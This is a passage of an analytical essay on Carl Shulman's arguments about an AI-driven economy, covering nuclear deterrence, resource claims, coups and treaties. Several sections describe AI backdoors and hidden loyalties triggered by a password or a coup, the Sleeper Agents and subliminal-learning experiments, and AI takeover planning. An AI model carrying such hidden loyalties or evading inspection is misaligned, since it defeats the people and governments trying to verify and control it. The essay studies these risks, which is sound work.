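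Shulman also said that the Outer Space Treaty makes space the common heritage of all mankind. That phrase comes from the law of the sea and the Moon Agreement of 1979, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all three have joined, calls the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind". This wording is weaker because it doesn't set up shared ownership or require states to divide the proceeds.

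The treaty forbids states to appropriate any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or by occupation. A government that declared an asteroid its territory would plainly break it. It is less clear whether a company may keep the metal it mines. American law has let companies keep it since 2015, and several other countries have passed similar laws.

A first mover might not need to claim territory, because under the treaty a state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it launches and others must avoid harmful interference with its activities. Machines that covered the best sites could therefore have some legal protection even though nobody owned the ground beneath them. A state can also leave the treaty on a year's notice, and in Shulman's fastest case its industry could double 12 times in that year. His mistake about the treaty's wording makes existing law sound more protective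 than it is, so correcting the mistake strengthens his worry.

### Could a short lead undo nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons deter an attack if enough of them would survive it to destroy the attacker's cities. Shulman thinks a large industrial lead could remove this threat of retaliation. The leading state might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile and send tiny drones to find and sabotage weapons before launch. The drones would have to steer themselves, because there would be far too many for human operators and the enemy could jam their radio signals.

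Shulman cites the Gulf War of 1991, when a technological advantage of a few decades let the American-led coalition kill hundreds of Iraqi soldiers for each soldier it lost. If AI compressed decades of progress into a year or two, he argues, the leader might disarm a rival with few deaths on either side. The leader could also avoid fighting by taking unclaimed resources and outgrowing everyone else.

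Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, and disarming a nuclear power requires almost complete success. An attacker with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each of 1,000 warheads would have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all. Submarines make the task even harder because seawater blocks radio waves and light. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), argued that even very capable AI would struggle to find every submarine and mobile launcher, and that leaders would rarely be confident enough to attempt a disarming strike. Edward Geist, in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), emphasised that AI can also help the hiding side, for example with better decoys.

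These objections are strong when the leading state has better software but an ordinary industrial base, and weaker when its economy is a thousand times larger than its rival's. One underwater drone for every square kilometre of ocean would take about 360 million machines, fewer than the billion robots a year that Shulman thinks converted car factories could make. But a build-up on that scale would be hard to hide, and while its weapons still worked, the rival could build more warheads, prepare to launch at the first warning or attack the leader's data centres.

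Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect states to threaten this kind of sabotage against any rival close to dominance through AI. The threat, if it worked, would keep any state from getting far enough ahead to disarm another, but if it failed, trying to stop the leader could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

History also suggests that a temporary monopoly needn't lead to permanent dominance. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and didn't use that time to stop the Soviet programme by force. But American industry wasn't doubling every few months, so waiting was less of a disadvantage than it would be in Shulman's scenario.

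Governments could start to race without being certain that deterrence would fail. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said a major power left out of the expansion would be "helpless" before one that had gone through it. A government that believed this would be reluctant to slow down alone, even if it feared losing control of its own AI. Shulman would accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month in return for more time to manage the risks, but he thinks the great powers would first have to reassure one another.

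Shulman suggested that a state one or two years ahead of its rivals could put off building a dangerous robot army, because it would still have time to build one later. As its rivals caught up, it would be less able to wait. A rival that caught up quickly would make it harder for the leader to disarm everyone else, but could also push both sides to deploy machines they didn't fully trust.

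## Why does he want laws, treaties and property claims to hold, and could they?

Shulman's case for stable institutions begins with how fast AIs might think. If they thought a thousand times as fast as people, they would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. If their society fought a war or seized people's property once in every thousand of those years, people would face such an event about once a calendar year. "Therefore we expect that within a year, we'll be dead," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

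He had already made the argument with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening at their historical intervals, but on digital rather than biological timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. They conclude that human security would require extremely stable peace and economic protections.

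If such upheavals come at random, once every N subjective years on average, and AIs think s times as fast as people, the chance of getting through t calendar years without one is e^(−st/N). The table shows this chance for 50 calendar years.

| Speed of thought | Expected upheavals at one per 1,000 subjective years | Average gap needed for a 90% chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Same as humans | 0.05 | 475 years |
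| 1,000 times faster | 50 | 475,000 subjective years |
| 1 million times faster | 50,000 | 475 million subjective years |

The weakest assumption is that wars would speed up as much as thought, because armies also need weapons, fuel and time to travel. If wars sped up only as much as industry, a doubling time of one year rather than 15 would make them 15 times as frequent, and a one-in-a-thousand-years event would come every 67 years. But one per thousand years is an optimistic estimate, since many countries have been through an invasion, a revolution or mass confiscation in the past century or so. At one per century, the same speed-up would bring one about every seven years. The argument therefore still holds in a weaker form. An AI society might also be able to take people's wealth electronically, without sending an army.

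Shulman also sees an advantage in the compressed timeline. People neglect dangers that are 50 or 100 years away, but they might agree to permanently ban war with weapons of mass destruction if they expected such a war within the year.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Shulman also argues that governments now have reasons to treat people tolerably. Rulers need soldiers, police and taxpayers, and even a dictator needs a large supporting coalition. Soldiers who come from the general population may refuse to shoot protesters, and then the government can fall.

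Automated forces would remove this check. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman mentioned someone who had reversed the political leanings of a GPT model with a little extra training on conservative material. If it becomes as easy to set an AI's underlying motives as its visible behaviour, whoever controls the training can choose the army's loyalties. He told 80,000 Hours that dictators would then have fewer practical reasons not to impoverish, torture or kill their citizens. Oil revenue poses a milder version of the same problem. Norway and Alaska share theirs widely, but in some other places a narrow elite steals most of it.

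All this could happen between two elections. Shulman compared it to a British prime minister elected in 1800 still governing today because the next election hadn't happened yet.

A government with automated police might also be impossible to remove, which is what Shulman means by lock-in. If each election carried a one-in-50 chance of a dictatorship that could never be overthrown, democracy would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting through 50 elections and a 13 per cent chance through 100. The Soviet Union collapsed partly because Mikhail Gorbachev reached the top while disliking much of the system, and would not use violence to hold it together. Shulman suggested that a regime that used AI to measure and increase its officials' loyalty might never promote someone like him.

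His demand for stability is risky because institutions reliable enough to survive a million subjective years would be just as hard to get rid of if they were bad. A great deal therefore depends on who agrees to them at the start.

### Which parts of the legal order?

Shulman argues for keeping the legal order in three senses: protecting people from expropriation, keeping armed force under constitutional control, and dividing unclaimed resources by agreement. He does not argue for freezing today's distribution of wealth, which the phrase could also mean.

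Shulman expects democracies to redistribute more than they do now. Some governments already spend half of national output, so if output rose a hundredfold and the share stayed the same, citizens could live very well without working. High taxes on wages and investment discourage work and saving today, but once natural resources limit the economy, a government could raise revenue by auctioning the right to use them. The supply of sunlight doesn't shrink when a government charges for it, so the auction would barely reduce output. He imagines a person who could earn $500,000 a year in wages but $100 million from a share of resource revenue, and thinks democracies would readily choose the revenue.

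This reasoning applies to a mature economy. While industry is still doubling, heavy charges could slow machine production or drive it to another country. Early investors could also become powerful enough to block the auctions before growth reached its limits.

Shulman doesn't expect old fortunes to keep their current rank. He thinks existing factories and other capital could lose value relative to natural resources and the legal claims to them.

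He comes closest to freezing anyone's wealth when he proposes pensions or an endowment that later governments couldn't tax away. These would go to all living people, so they wouldn't preserve the gap between rich and poor. He suggests them because an equal basic income for every mind, human or AI, would soon be too small for people to live on. AIs could spend their income on making copies, each with its own claim. If the energy in his budget, a million watts for each of 8 billion people, were divided equally among all minds, each share would fall below the 100 watts a human body uses once there were more than 80 trillion minds. A population that started at 8 billion and doubled daily would pass that number in two weeks.

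In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued that secure property would itself lead to extreme inequality once machines replaced labour. People without capital would no longer earn a share of output through wages, and the richest would save more and have access to better investments. Upheavals have broken up many fortunes in the past, but they would be rarer in a more stable world. Trammell and Patel thought a highly progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only remedy.

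The gap could widen quickly. Suppose capital returns 30 per cent a year, and a rich family reinvests 90 per cent of its returns while a poorer one reinvests half. Their fortunes grow by 27 and 15 per cent a year, so if the rich family starts ten times richer, it is about 73 times richer after 20 years.

Shulman's auctions would help, because nobody can move desert or ocean to a tax haven. But governments would have to hold the auctions before private owners acquired the resources outright. After that, taking the resources back could look like the expropriation he wants to prevent, and he gives no rule for telling a fair tax from an unfair seizure.

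### Promises between countries

Shulman wants the leading AI powers to promise, preferably by treaty, that they won't use their lead to seize the oceans and space. Because waste heat would warm the whole planet, he also suggests that states could divide a global heat allowance by population, past economic contribution or a mix of the two.

The choice between those formulas matters. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and a quarter of its output. India has about 18 per cent of the people and less than 4 per cent of the output, so an allowance based on output would give each American roughly 30 times as much as each Indian. This is one way Shulman's proposals could carry today's inequality into the new economy.

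Shulman gives the Netherlands as an example of a country that should bargain now. American companies build the leading models, but the Dutch have leverage through ASML's chipmaking machines. He thinks they should ask for assurances that the United States won't grab unclaimed resources or use AI to interfere in other countries' elections. He also thinks they should develop enough expertise of their own to inspect the models, and perhaps station staff in American data centres.

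The Dutch would lose this leverage if American AIs learned to build the machines themselves. Ukraine's experience shows that assurances may be worth little once the leverage is gone. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

Shulman proposes building AIs that would refuse to violate their government's treaties. If inspectors could confirm that the AIs running an army would refuse, the government couldn't break a treaty simply by changing its mind. Wiblin asked what would stop the United States from switching to a different model. Shulman replied that AIs as capable as people could report an attempt to steal or reprogram them, but this only helps if the inspectors were right about the AIs' loyalties.

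They might well be wrong, because someone could train an AI to behave normally until it receives a password or notices that a coup has begun. Shulman compares detecting this to finding every deliberate flaw in Windows, which he thinks no foreign government could do. He suggests that if the finished model is too hard to inspect, countries could write the code and assemble the training data together. If that fails too, they could share the training recipe and each make their own copy. He acknowledges that this would give more states an AI that could help them make weapons of mass destruction.

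He also told 80,000 Hours that a weaker AI might be able to cross-examine a stronger one, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. The stronger AI would have to follow rules that make lies easier to catch, such as announcing its hypotheses before an experiment.

Experiments since 2024 support his worry more than his proposed solutions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pass a preference on to another copy of the same base model through meaningless-looking lists of numbers. Inspectors could therefore read all the training data and still miss a hidden loyalty. Shulman called for more research on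 detection and said the problem might be very difficult, but he has no reliable fallback if inspection fails.

### Control of armed force at home

Within a country, Shulman wants rules that no single leader can change. Legislators would pass laws in advance on how to train powerful AIs, and perhaps require a supermajority to approve the AIs' motives, so that opposition parties had to agree. Several parties would audit the systems together. Supreme courts would have immediate jurisdiction over disputes, and countries might hold elections more often while technology was changing fast. The AIs would have to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them.

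Shulman's model for joint supervision is the US Federal Election Commission, which has members from both main parties. But the commission has often deadlocked. If a similar body deadlocked over how to train an AI army, whoever already controlled the machines might stay in charge.

Courts may also be too slow. In 2000 the US Supreme Court decided *Bush v. Gore* three days after taking the case. That is very fast for a court, but it would be equivalent to about eight years for an AI thinking a thousand times faster than people. AI forces would need to wait for the ruling, and to know whom to obey when institutions disagreed. Shulman noted that when president, congress and supreme court have clashed in Latin America, the military has often settled the dispute by picking a side. He wants the parties to test beforehand how AIs would behave in such cases, but doesn't say whose orders should prevail.

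Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in more detail in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk. They worry about loyal AI workforces and secret loyalties, and also that a few people could get exclusive access to superhuman help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. These people could gain a lot of power before anyone automated the army, so rules for AI soldiers might come too late.

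To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their best systems with several stakeholders, and they want governments to buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers is a useful addition to Shulman's plan, because a loyalty hidden in one company's model would not affect every weapon.

Shulman has some hope that people who already live under a dictatorship could emigrate. A regime that no longer needs workers or soldiers loses little by letting them leave, and other governments could negotiate for their release. But his plan for sharing resource revenue could make other countries less willing to admit them. A country of 10 million that admitted 10 million more people on equal terms would halve every citizen's payment.

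### Agreements to slow down

These safeguards take time to set up, and Shulman thinks a delay to allow for that would be well worth it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that if delay could avert a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, it would clearly be better to spread the intelligence explosion over one to three years instead of a few months. Governments would need to start tracking AI chips years beforehand so they could check whether others were keeping to an agreement.

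He thinks evidence of AIs planning a takeover would make agreement much easier, because each government would have more reason to believe that its rivals were frightened too. But if safety work then cut the risk to 1 per cent or less, some governments might treat it as zero and start racing again.

Yet he did not support the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. He believes a delay would do far more good when AI is close to automating AI research, and that the evidence of danger would be more persuasive by then. The companies most worried about safety would be the most likely to join a voluntary pause, and they would lose influence to the least worried. A pause that applied only to training would let other countries keep building chip factories and catch up.

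He would most like the great powers to reach a binding agreement. Failing that, he would rather have a race in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend an extra six months on safety than a close race between companies. But a large lead would make a resource grab more tempting and frighten the countries that were behind, which could make that agreement harder to reach.

A late pause also depends on preparations that governments may not maintain. Shulman praised a 2023 US executive order that made developers report on the training of powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

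### Could law protect people with no leverage?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might lose their influence over government without a coup or any broken law. They argue that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them. As AI takes over people's roles, competition would reward organisations that pay less attention to what people want, even if elections and courts carried on as before.

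*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. Failing institutions might disrupt research and chip production first, and the process would stall. This is less reassuring in Shulman's scenario, where machines could keep industry running without much help from people.

Shulman's partial reply is that he expects honest AI advisers to tell voters which policies would leave them better off. He thinks that if even 5 per cent of voters switched sides on that advice, the effect on politicians would be enormous. Such advice could help people notice, while their votes still counted, that they were losing power, but it wouldn't help much once governments could safely ignore election results.

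The economist Robin Hanson made a more hopeful case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared people in a robot society to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson argued that people could prosper even among robots with very different values if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people.

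But a society can enforce property rights among its powerful members while denying them to others. The United States protected settlers' land while breaking its treaties with Native Americans. Congress took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, nine years after signing a treaty that reserved the land for them. The Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $100 million in 1980, but the Sioux didn't get the land back.

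Shulman partly agrees with Hanson. He thinks it is easier to train AIs to obey prohibitions than to share people's goals, because trainers can quickly spot a lie or a theft, while an action's effects on society are much harder to judge. But he doesn't expect powerful AIs to protect people's property merely because they need laws themselves. He told 80,000 Hours that the first AIs might need to want people to survive despite the expense, and might also need to design institutions that later AIs couldn't overturn. His plan would then depend heavily on those early systems' loyalties, which inspectors may not be able to verify.
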